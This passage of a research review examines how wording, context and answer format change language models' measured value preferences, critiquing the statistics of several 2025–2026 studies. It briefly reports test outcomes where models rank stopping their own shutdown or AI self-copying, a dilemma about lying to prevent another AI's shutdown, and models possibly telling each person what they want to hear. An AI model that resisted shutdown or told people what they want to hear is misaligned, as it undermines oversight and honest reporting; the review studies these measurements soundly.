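In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) reworded a general questionnaire and a set of concrete scenarios. Psychologists use the questionnaire to measure ten basic human values. It has forty short descriptions of people, and the model rates each person's resemblance to itself from 1 to 6. The scenarios come from 3,000 Reddit posts by people seeking advice, such as a parent whose former partner wants to introduce their son to a new girlfriend. Each scenario offers four actions that stand for different values. Ten models answered five versions of each prompt.

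Wording affected the questionnaire results more than the scenario results. The standard deviation across the five versions was 9.3% of the average score for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenarios. That is about 0.37 points on the six-point scale for a value with an average rating of 4, and about a quarter of a percentage point for a value that a model chose 10% of the time in the scenarios.

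The questionnaire was reworded much more heavily than the scenarios, so the results do not establish that models answer concrete questions more consistently than abstract ones. The scenario versions are nearly identical. One asks for "the most appropriate action" and another for "the single best action", while the Reddit post and the four options stay the same. Among the questionnaire versions, one asks about the model's "personality", another asks about its reasoning patterns, and another tells it to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its "current internal state".

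Even the rating scale changes, with "somewhat" like or aligned with the model corresponding to a rating of 4 in four versions and 3 in the fifth. A model that consistently described itself as somewhat similar to a person would therefore get different scores across versions.

The scores also average over very different numbers of questions. The questionnaire has about four items per value, whereas the scenario results come from 15,000 questions for most models. If a new wording changed a thousand answers from security to benevolence and another thousand from benevolence to security, the scenario scores would not change. The 2.5% figure shows that the overall profile is stable, but it does not measure how often individual choices changed.

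Total scores can also shift when individual answers look stable. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the official wording of the Political Compass, a 62-item test of political views, with a paraphrased version. The models' answers to the two versions were strongly correlated, but their measured political positions shifted. This can happen when many small changes go in the same direction, because they add up in the total but have little effect on the correlation.

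*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides separate evidence that the wording of concrete scenarios matters little. In one scenario, a dog and a watercolour are out in the rain, and the model chooses which to move under an awning first. Rewording 262 such prompts produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models chose to protect the dog, or its equivalent in other scenarios, first. These are also overall rates, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

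### When wording matters most

These experiments suggest that wording might matter most when the preference is weak, the question is abstract, or neither option is objectively better. The evidence for each of these conditions is mixed.

Weak preferences should be more sensitive to wording for a simple statistical reason. Suppose a new wording adds 0.5 to the difference between two options' scores in a Bradley–Terry model. A model that picked the favoured option 50% of the time would then pick it 62% of the time, but one that picked it 95% of the time would only rise to 97%. A small change in the other direction can also reverse a preference of 55%, but reversing a preference of 95% would take a very large one.

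*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found this pattern in models' judgments about who was at fault in personal conflicts described on Reddit. The study measured how much each of four models varied when judging the same story repeatedly, then edited the stories. Edits changed the verdict more often in stories where the repeated judgments varied more, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49.

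Part of this relationship is unavoidable. If a model gives one verdict 60% of the time and another 40%, two of its answers will differ 48% of the time even if nobody edits the story. Some of the edits also went beyond rewording, such as changing the narrator or adding remarks like "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Minor edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Repeating the original prompt changed about 8%, so the minor edits had no clear effect beyond random variation.

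Comparisons between models give less support to the idea that stronger preferences are less sensitive to wording. In Blumer and colleagues' experiment with cities, the variance between pairs was almost the same for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.012) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.011), which suggests preferences of similar strength. But the variance from wording was 0.011 for Claude and only 0.001 for Gemini. Scherrer and colleagues also found that models were about as inconsistent across question forms in clear moral scenarios as in ambiguous ones. The strength of a preference may help predict which of a model's answers will change, but it is a poor predictor of the model's overall sensitivity to wording.

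It is still unclear whether general questions are more sensitive to wording than scenarios. Gu and colleagues assumed so when they paraphrased only their general questions, and Huang and colleagues' figures suggest the same. But none of these studies reworded general questions and scenarios to the same extent and counted how many individual answers changed. Until a study does, there is no good reason to use a single wording for scenarios.

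The evidence is weakest for the idea that wording matters most when neither option is objectively better. Blumer and colleagues' experiment can't test this because none of its pairs had an objectively better option. MoralChoice allows the comparison, and answers were no more consistent in its clear scenarios than in its ambiguous ones. Faghih and colleagues found that wording can matter even for factual and mathematical questions, which have correct answers. An objective difference unrelated to preference can even make wording matter more, as numerical and alphabetical order did when the prompt said "put first".

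## Experiments that change the context

Researchers can also change the situation in which the model has to choose while keeping the question and options the same. These experiments bear on a strong claim Mazeika and colleagues made in 2025, that large language models have coherent value systems that stay much the same however someone asks about them.

### The claim under test

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They summarised each model's choices in a Thurstonian utility model. It resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but each outcome has a variance as well as a score, so a model can be more erratic about some outcomes than about others:

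$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the score, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\Phi$ converts $z$ into a probability using the normal distribution. For GPT-4o, the fitted scores predicted the favoured option in 92.0% of the pairs that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

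The researchers changed the prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in five ways. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation and added typing errors, and asked which option the model "would select" instead of which it preferred. They also replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue", and put unrelated software code before the question. After each change they refitted the utilities and compared them with those from the other versions. The correlations were high for both models, and when the researchers varied the temperature, the correlation stayed above 0.99.

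They also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes as the amount of software code grew over ten steps. For GPT-4o-mini, the utilities drifted with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, which they describe as minimal. If those slopes are per step, the fastest-moving outcome shifted by about 0.6 on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. That is much smaller than the gap between the kayak and asteroid outcomes, but it could easily change the order of two similar outcomes.

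The difference matters because Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o, for example, valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. To get such figures, they fitted a curve $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$ for each country, where $N$ is the number of lives, and looked for quantities with equal utility. If two countries have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is

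$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

Because of the exponential, small changes in utility can change exchange rates a lot. Suppose the slope is 0.25 and the outcomes' utilities have a standard deviation of 1. If a new prompt adds a random shift of about 0.12 to each utility, the old and new utilities still have a correlation of 0.99, but a typical exchange rate changes by a factor of about two. High correlations across 500 very different outcomes are therefore good evidence that the broad ordering is stable, but weak evidence that the exchange rates are.

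Mazeika and colleagues also showed that one added line can greatly change the utilities. When the prompt began with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden", the model chose as that politician might. The model's utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. This is not a failure of robustness, since the prompt asked for someone else's preferences. But most real use of a model falls somewhere between irrelevant code and an explicit role, and none of the five checks covered such use.

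### The same choices in five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between two options while writing a Reddit post, a news article, a school essay or a video script. Each of these prompts began with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post", gave the two options, and ended with an instruction to write the piece and state a choice. A fifth version asked the question with no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering, and they made about 1.2 million choices in total.

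In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. For each trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's choices differed between each pair of contexts. The choices differed in 111 of 300 tests, or 37%. Llama 3.1 8B's choices differed least often, in 15 of 60 tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's most often, in 33 of 60.

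They also measured a bias towards countries in the Global North (roughly, the richer ones), which Kerche, Zook and Graham had found in GPT-4o-mini. The measure is the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones, so a positive number means the model favours the North. Between the contexts where a model favoured the North most and least, the measure differed by an average of 1.9 positions on subjective traits and 0.4 on factual ones. When writing a video script, all five models ranked southern countries higher, relative to northern ones, than they did on average across the contexts.

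The other experiment used 50 outcomes, mostly from the areas where Mazeika and colleagues drew their most worrying conclusions, such as human life and self-preservation. The overall ranking was very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

The two figures are compatible. The formula for the rank correlation is

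$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the change in an outcome's rank and $n$ is the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 still allows a typical change of about four positions (the root mean square). The average change was 2.5 positions.

Each outcome counted in the 60.8% figure also had ten chances to change, one for each pair of contexts. After correcting for the number of tests, 21.9% of the individual comparisons were significant. If those changes had been spread evenly, more than 90% of outcomes would have had at least one, so the changes must be concentrated in certain outcomes.

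| Domain | Example | Average change in rank | Significant comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 100 elephants saved | 3.1 | 34 |
| Human life | One death averted in Europe | 2.9 | 24 |
| Self-preservation | The model stops an attempt to shut it down | 2.7 | 22 |
| AI agency | An AI system gains control of 100 computer chips | 2.7 | 19 |
| Money | The model receives $100 | 2.1 | 20 |
| World events | Nuclear war breaks out | 1.4 | 7 |

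Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context matters most where the choice has the least objective basis. A simpler explanation is that some outcomes are close together in utility. The 14 human-life outcomes differ only in the region and in whether someone avoids death or gains a year of healthy life, so a small change in utility can move one of them past several others. The world events include nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which stay at opposite ends of the ranking under almost any prompt. Trhlik and colleagues mention this uneven spacing but do not correct for it.

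A side experiment shows that ranks can be misleading. Nine models wrote texts on 100 topics in the same five contexts, and software scored the texts for emotion and personality. The models' ranking changed considerably between contexts, but a typical score differed from a reference text's score by only 0.3 percentage points.

Some changes in rank would matter to anyone who relied on the results, even if the shifts behind them are small. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when it wrote a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

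### What the rewording control covers

The evidence that context matters more than wording comes from the tests of Llama 3.3 70B described earlier. Trhlik and colleagues found significant shifts in 22 of 60 cases when they changed the context, but in only 3 of 30 after a light rewording. They tested the rewording only on Llama and only for the country comparisons, so they have no wording result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model most affected by context. The Llama result may not hold for Claude, since Blumer and colleagues found about ten times as much wording variance in Claude Haiku 4.5 as in Gemini 3 Flash when the models chose between cities.

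The gap between the effects of rewording and context also depends on the measure. Rewording moved a country by 0.36 positions on average and changing the context moved it by 1.03, but the first figure covers all six traits and the second covers only the subjective ones, where both effects are larger. On the subjective traits alone, the rankings had an average correlation of about 0.98 between the two wordings and 0.92 between contexts. With 15 countries, these correlations correspond to typical changes of about 0.9 and 1.7 positions, so by this measure context had roughly twice the effect of a light edit.

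The difference is larger for the bias towards the North, because changes in rank partly cancel out when averaged over countries. The table shows the bias of Llama 3.3 70B on subjective traits.

| Context | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Video script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

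The video script stands out under both wordings, so its effect does not come from one particular sentence. The significance tests support this. Context produced significant shifts in 31 of 60 tests with the new wording, and in 25 to 31 at four other temperatures. The original count of 22 was the lowest of the six. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, the count rose to 41.

Context therefore does seem to affect Llama's country rankings, but it is less clear which part of the context is responsible. The Reddit prompt has the model write a post "making your case" and the school prompt an essay "examining both countries", while the news prompt has no such instruction. An instruction to argue for one side could change a model's choices on any website. The reworded prompts kept these phrases, so the results can't separate the effect of the phrases from the effect of Reddit or school.

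### Ratios of noisy scores

For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues calculated an exchange rate in each of five contexts by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's. They then divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. Each model's median for this ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the five medians averaged 2.47.

These differ from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates. If saving one life in region A has twice the utility of saving one in region B, it is equivalent to saving two in B only if utility rises in proportion to the number saved. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility rises with the logarithm of that number. We therefore can't infer from the 2.47 how much their exchange rates would change, but judging by the formula above, the change could be much larger.

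A ratio of utilities also depends on where zero is. Trhlik and colleagues set the outcome "no change" to zero in every context. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, and a new context makes the model dislike the status quo by one unit more, without affecting its view of the other two. Their utilities become 3 and 2, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. Something like this seems to have happened to Mistral Small 4, which was strongly averse to the status quo when writing Reddit posts. The ratio can swing even more when an outcome's utility is close to zero, because it then involves dividing by a very small number. For one pair in twenty, Mistral's ratio changed by a factor of more than 155.

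Even five runs of the same context would show some change, since the measure compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest. If each utility had a random error of 10%, the ratio would typically appear to change by a factor of about 1.4. An error of 28% would be enough to produce a factor of 2.47. Each outcome took part in 980 comparisons per context, so the random error is probably well below 28% for most outcomes. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

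How much it does explain is unknown, because Trhlik and colleagues give no figure for repeated runs of one context. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3 30B answering without reasoning first, its median change fell from 2.33 to 1.36. That is about what a 10% error would produce if context had no effect. Reasoning may strengthen the effect of context, as they suggest, but it may also add noise. In the country comparisons, Llama made the same choice in both orders of the options 82% of the time with reasoning and 88% without it.

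The missing baseline would be easy to calculate because Trhlik and colleagues have published the individual choices. Someone could split the answers from each context in half, fit utilities to each half separately and measure how much the ratios differ between halves. The results about rank are better supported because their tests allow for random error.

### A question without a context

The bare question is also a context, so it does not necessarily measure a model's true preference better than the other contexts do. Even with no stated purpose, a question resembles certain kinds of text, such as a survey or an exam. The bare prompts in this study also told the model to compare the two options, never to call them equal, and to name a winner.

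Trhlik and colleagues found traces of this in the models' reasoning. When given no task, the models hedged heavily, and their vocabulary was closest to that of the news articles. They usually named a winner in the last third of their reasoning, but about halfway through in news articles.

The choices models made with the bare question were also somewhat unusual. If we leave out Reddit, the most distinctive context, the utility rankings from the bare question differed from those in the other three contexts by an average of 2.4 positions, while those three differed from one another by 2.0. In the country comparisons, all five models favoured the North more with the bare question than they did on average across the five contexts. For Llama 3.3 70B on subjective traits, the bias was 2.68 with the bare question and 2.08 on average.

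The average depends on which contexts the study includes, so it is not the true value either. It would be 2.43 without the video script and lower if the study had included more scripts. A researcher can report the bare question's result as that of one context among many, or choose contexts that represent a real use of the model.

### Adding a reason to a dilemma

A writing task changes many things at once, including the audience, the style and the speaker. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) made narrower changes to the ambiguous dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues' survey, in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

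The researchers used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each dilemma and checked the results by hand. A consequentialist variation states the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. An emotional variation describes the victims' suffering vividly. A relational variation replaces strangers with people close to the character the model plays; for example, the hostages become "your family". The final set has 302 dilemmas, with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations.

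The design averages over question forms while the context varies. Each of 22 models answered every version in three question forms, with the actions in both orders and ten repeats, for a total of 60 answers. Sauter and Schirmer then calculated the marginal action likelihood, the average probability of choosing an action across the forms, and subtracted the value for the original dilemma $x$ from the value for its variation $v(x)$:

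$$\text{shift} = p(a^* \mid v(x)) - p(a^* \mid x)$$

where $a^*$ is the action that breaks the rule. A model that always picks the first option, or reacts oddly to one of the question forms, does so in both terms, so much of that bias cancels out.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The average effect was largest for consequentialist variations and smallest for relational ones. Models that rarely broke the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as those that often did.

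An average shift of 10 points could mean that every dilemma moved by 10 points or that one in ten reversed completely. GPT-4o wrote only one wording of each variation, so the shift for a single dilemma also includes the effect of that wording. These effects should largely cancel out in averages over a hundred or more dilemmas.

However, a bias that affects a model's answers to all the variations would not cancel out. The variations give reasons only for breaking the rule, never for keeping it. Sauter and Schirmer also point out that they did not test morally irrelevant changes as a control. A model that favoured whichever action the text discussed at greater length could therefore look sensitive to moral reasons.

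An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gave further evidence that the shifts have something in common. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity for original and modified dilemmas and calculated the average difference for each type of variation. Adding this difference to the model's activity on 32 other dilemmas made the shifts larger, and subtracting it made them smaller. Accidents of wording in individual dilemmas would be unlikely to produce such a consistent effect, but the shared element could still be a sensitivity to emphasis rather than to reasons.

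To see whether people shift as well, Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma. Willingness to break the rule rose by 12 points for relational variations, 11 for emotional ones and 8 for consequentialist ones. This is the reverse of the models' order, and Sauter and Schirmer conclude that people and models are swayed by different details.

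The survey is too small to establish that. If the participants were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 people saw each one, and the standard error of the shift for a single dilemma could be 12 points, as large as the average shift. Over 20 dilemmas, the relational and consequentialist averages differ by about 4 points, with a standard error of up to 3.

Noise in the human data also affects the comparison of individual dilemmas. For six selected models, the correlations between the models' shifts and people's shifts ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 3 of the 18 correlations did. With human data this noisy, low correlations would be expected even if a model reacted exactly as people do. The survey does show that people's choices also depend on these details, so a shift in a model's choices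 is not enough to show that it lacks a preference.

### Contexts that should matter and contexts that should not

Whether a shift counts as an error depends on whether the context is *relevant*, meaning that it changes a reason for choosing one option over the other. The news that the hostages are your family is relevant for anyone who thinks people owe more to their relatives than to strangers, while unrelated software code is not.

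The other two variations are harder to classify. They are designed to leave the outcomes unchanged and only make them more explicit or vivid. The consequentialist variations had the largest average effect on the models, even though a model that had fully accounted for the original dilemma would have little reason to change its answer when the text spelled out a benefit that was already there. The models may have overlooked the benefit at first, or treated its mention as a hint about the expected answer.

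A context's relevance also depends on the question. Whether a text is a Reddit post or a school essay may affect which country its writer would call "cool", but it doesn't affect where people live longest. The factual traits in the country experiment therefore test the effect of irrelevant contexts. Across the five models, the context significantly changed choices about life expectancy in 16 of 50 tests, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Six of the 16 were from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none were from Qwen3 30B.

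Some of the effect of context is therefore error, but the errors seem to be small. With so many answers per test, even a slight shift can be statistically significant, and the bias towards the North changed much less on factual traits than on subjective ones. Most of the change on subjective traits must have some other cause.

Trhlik and colleagues see variation across contexts as a sign that models have a family of stances instead of a single set of values. If they are right, researchers who find that a model gives equal weight to lives in every region when asked a question without context have learned little about what it will do when it drafts a news article. That is a serious problem for safety tests, which usually cover only a few contexts.

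The movement could also be a sensible response to the task. A model that writes a video script is writing words for a person to say on camera, so "state which country you prefer" may mean that person's preference. This would be a milder version of what the model does when told to be Joe Biden. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted.

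If only the guess changed, the experiment measured a preference about what to write in each task. That is weak evidence of what the model would choose for itself, if it is disposed to choose anything.

Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests. According to their summary, the model's choices between paired options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though the test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario about model welfare. A model that recommends different books to a teacher and a child is responding to what they need, but one that names a different favourite task depending on who asks may be telling each person what they want to hear.

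Experiments could separate these readings by adding contexts where the readings predict different results. In one version of the hostage dilemma, the hostages could be your family. In another, the gang's leader could be your brother, and in a third, the building could have a green door. A model that responds to family ties should become more willing to kill the leader in the first version, less willing in the second and no different in the third. A model that breaks the rule more often whenever the text mentions family would shift the same way in the first two, and one that reacts to any added detail would shift in the third as well. Testing the original and these three versions in four wordings each, with both orders and five repeats, would take 160 answers per dilemma.

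Researchers would still have to decide how much a model should respond to a relevant context. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal assistant may need to apply rules the same way regardless of who is involved, while a personal assistant may need to take relationships into account. A 10-point shift towards protecting a relative could then be a fault in the legal assistant but reasonable in the personal assistant.

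## Experiments that change the answer options and the scoring

Paraphrasing cannot reveal the effect of an answer format that all the paraphrases share. Gu and colleagues, for example, used eleven wordings of a question, all with yes-or-no answers. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, asked models 206 survey questions about values and averaged the answers over three prompt styles. When they reversed the option labels, so that "Very important" became D instead of A, the averaged answers still changed substantially, though less in larger models. Models that were stable across prompt styles also tended to be stable when the labels changed, so paraphrases can help identify an unstable model, but they do not remove the effect of the format.

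The format also determines whether the model has to choose. In January 2026, Mahajan and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding neutral options to an existing test of values and giving it to 24 models.

### How one question becomes ten dilemmas

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a method called LitmusValues to rank 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To get a model's stated preferences, they asked it which of two values mattered more. They asked about every pair in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions.

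For the contextual choices, Chiu and colleagues built a dataset called AIRiskDilemmas. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each of 1,040 short yes-or-no seed questions into ten dilemmas. Each dilemma needed a sentence of background, a sentence explaining the conflict and a question about whether to take one action, with no clear right answer. To keep the dilemmas varied, they included in the prompt those already written for the same seed question and asked for a completely different scenario. They then picked 3,000 of the dilemmas at random, about three per seed question.

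One seed question is whether the model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep that AI from being shut down. In one of the ten dilemmas expanded from it, the other AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting it down would halt clinical trials that are helping terminal patients. This adds patients' lives to the stakes, so the choice is no longer the one in the seed question. The ten dilemmas therefore can't show how context changes the answer to that question.

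The scenarios are designed to set values against each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values that support each of the two actions. When a model picks an action, the values that support it are counted as winning against the values that support the other action. The values are then ranked from these wins with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

The two rankings had little in common. Their correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither is statistically significant, since with 16 values a correlation has to reach about 0.50 in either direction. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about it in general and first in the dilemmas.

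Chiu and colleagues also concluded that contextual choices are more consistent than stated preferences. Claude's rankings from five domains of dilemmas agreed at 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, and its rankings from the five general wordings agreed at 0.55. However, in every dilemma "Action 1" means doing the thing in question and "Action 2" means not doing it. A model that always replied "Action 2" would rank highly whichever values usually count against acting, and its rankings would probably be similar in every domain. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the answer format.

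### Letting models decline to choose

Mahajan and colleagues compared forced choice with a version that added two options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Their five general wordings vary the question but always list the four options in the same order. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings with no neutral option, with one in the general questions only, and with one in both parts of the test.

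| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Much higher for many models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the general questions allowed neutral answers, the models declined to rank the two values in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model, although forced choice had produced a complete ranking for each of them.

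Mahajan and colleagues discarded the neutral answers and ranked the values by how often they won the remaining comparisons. They attribute the higher correlation to filtering. A model that has to choose between two values it treats as equal still names one, and its choice may depend on something unrelated to its behaviour in the dilemmas, such as which word sounds more principled. Position bias would mostly cancel out across the two orders. When the model can decline to choose, these answers drop out and the stronger preferences remain.

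This explanation is plausible but untested. The forced baseline reproduces Chiu and colleagues' procedure, whose questions include "In practice, do you act in favor of" one value or the other. The new questions ask which value should generally take priority when the two conflict, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma. If the baseline kept the older wordings, part of the improvement could come from the change of question. A test could keep the wording fixed and drop from the forced answers the pairs on which the model was neutral when it had the option. If filtering is the cause, the correlation should rise just as much.

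The low correlations in the last row have a simpler cause, a shortage of data. Many models declined to choose in most of the dilemmas, and some Mistral models in nearly all of them. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values typically have a correlation of about 0.26, positive or negative, by chance, so a ranking based on the few remaining choices can easily give a correlation near or below zero. The low correlations therefore don't show that a model's stated and contextual preferences conflict.

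The answer format also affected whether more capable models appeared to have more similar rankings. When only the general questions allowed neutral answers, capability and similarity had a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. Under the other two formats, there was no significant relationship.

Another experiment by Mahajan and colleagues raises a doubt about the dilemmas. They gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. If the test works and the model obeys, the stated ranking and the ranking inferred from its choices should become much more alike. The correlation rarely improved, and for the Claude models it consistently fell. The models may have ignored the instruction, but the labels on the actions could also explain the result. A model that treats an action as protecting privacy will appear to disobey if Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled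 that action as professionalism.

### What discarding neutral answers costs

Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers because keeping them would create many ties, which make rankings hard to compare. But a value's rank then no longer reflects how often the model had a preference about it.

In the general questions, each value appears in 150 comparisons. Suppose a model is neutral in 147 of those involving privacy and favours privacy in the other three. For truthfulness, it is neutral in 50, favours truthfulness in 80 and favours the other value in 20. If neutral answers are left out, privacy wins 100% of its comparisons and truthfulness wins 80%, so privacy ranks higher. If a neutral answer instead counts as half a win for each side, privacy scores 51% and truthfulness 70%, which describes this model better.

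The surviving comparisons are not a random sample either. If the model chooses a side only when privacy is paired with a value it ranks low, privacy's win rate will be higher than it would be against all 15 other values.

High neutrality rates also leave very little data. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models with rates above 99%, but a model with a rate of 98% would still have only 24 decisive answers to 1,200 general questions with which to rank 16 values. Existing extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties would use all the answers. At the least, a study should report the neutrality rate next to the ranking, because a model that favours privacy in 3 of 150 answers and is neutral in the rest differs from one that favours it in all 150, even though both have a win rate of 100%.

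### Whether a neutral answer means no preference

Adding a neutral option can remove an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries from that study. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons.

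Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal valuations are largely a product of forced choice. Their result shows that GPT-4o doesn't express such a preference when it can answer "No preference", but it leaves open what the forced answers measure. The model may have no leaning, in which case trivial features of the prompt determine its forced answers. Or it may have a leaning that it expresses only when forced to choose, because it learned in training that all lives count equally.

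Tests of social bias suggest that forced answers are often more than noise. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, had ten open-weight models choose between options such as a man and a woman, with and without the answer "Prefer not to answer". When asked who had probably made a toxic statement, the models declined 29% of the time on average. Their remaining answers were just as lopsided, with an average gap between the two genders of 94 percentage points, compared with 89 under forced choice.

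Marcuzzi and colleagues describe the effect of the neutral option as marginal, but it was larger where models used the option most. On ambiguous questions from the stereotype test BBQ, the models chose it 80–99.7% of the time, and the average gap in their remaining answers fell to 12 points, from 23 under forced choice. Forced choice had therefore roughly doubled the apparent bias in that test.

The models also sometimes said that they were choosing at random. In a test with pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, Marcuzzi and colleagues looked at cases where a model's replies suggested a random choice in both orders of the options. A model that did choose at random would pick the same sentence both times in about half of these cases, but the ten models did so in 59–82% of them. These figures are rough because the researchers identified such replies by searching for keywords.

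A neutral option can also leave a ranking unchanged. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 13 models resolved conflicts between sources of information. Adding the answer "Can't be answered" didn't change the order of preferred sources for 11 of them. The experiment used the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. Even when the neutral answer is the most likely, the probabilities of the other two show which one the model prefers, so every comparison can be used.

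A neutral answer can be a mistake. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of someone's preferences and asked whether that person preferred one item to another. The lists answered only some of these questions. Offering the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise the questions that the lists didn't answer, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even for questions that they did. A preference study could check for this by including a few pairs for which a neutral answer would be implausible, such as receiving $10 or $10,000. A model that answers "Depends" to such a pair is probably reacting to the option being offered.

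A leaning that appears only under forced choice can still count as a model preference, but whether it matters depends on how the model is used. A model that must recommend one of two job candidates cannot answer "Equal", so the forced result is relevant. A model that helps write a policy on medical aid can treat countries equally, and for that purpose GPT-4o's neutral answers are at least as informative as its forced choices.

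### Scales, separate ratings and longer answers

Smaller format changes also affect the results. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale and varied whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option. Each change significantly altered the answers of all five models, often by more than the typical difference between countries. That difference is fairly easy to exceed, because a country's score is an average over many people, whereas a single answer on a four-point scale can only move in steps of a third of the scale.

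They also had the models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Switching between scales of four, five and six points significantly changed the ratings on five of six cultural dimensions. Having the models rate each letter separately instead of comparing the two changed the ratings on three dimensions.

Asking about each option separately can hide a preference. When Marcuzzi and colleagues asked about one person at a time, as in "Should the school hire Mary?", most models treated men and women almost equally in several of the tests. When the models had to choose between a man and a woman, Llama 3.1 70B favoured women by 77 points in a test of who should receive an advantage. These results need not conflict, because a model can accept both candidates when asked about each one and still prefer one when it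 has to choose, as an employer might.

Asking models for written answers instead of a choice from fixed options can change the results. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked models about government actions that restrict a right, such as free movement during a natural disaster. The models either gave a rating from 1 to 5 or wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale. On a subset of 20 scenarios, the written answers of nine of the 11 models differed significantly from the ratings of four human annotators, mostly because the models endorsed the restrictions more. No model's direct ratings differed significantly from the annotators'. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, in *Break the Checkbox*, also found that removing the fixed options changed the results of cultural surveys, but there the models' answers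 moved closer to people's.

Answer length may also matter. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied five families of small models using 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In the short format, the model chose an action, and its choices determined a score for each of 301 values. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values behind each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

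The scores from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. The long answers also produced rankings that differed from one another. The rankings from 5 arguments differed more from the other two sets than those two sets did from each other.

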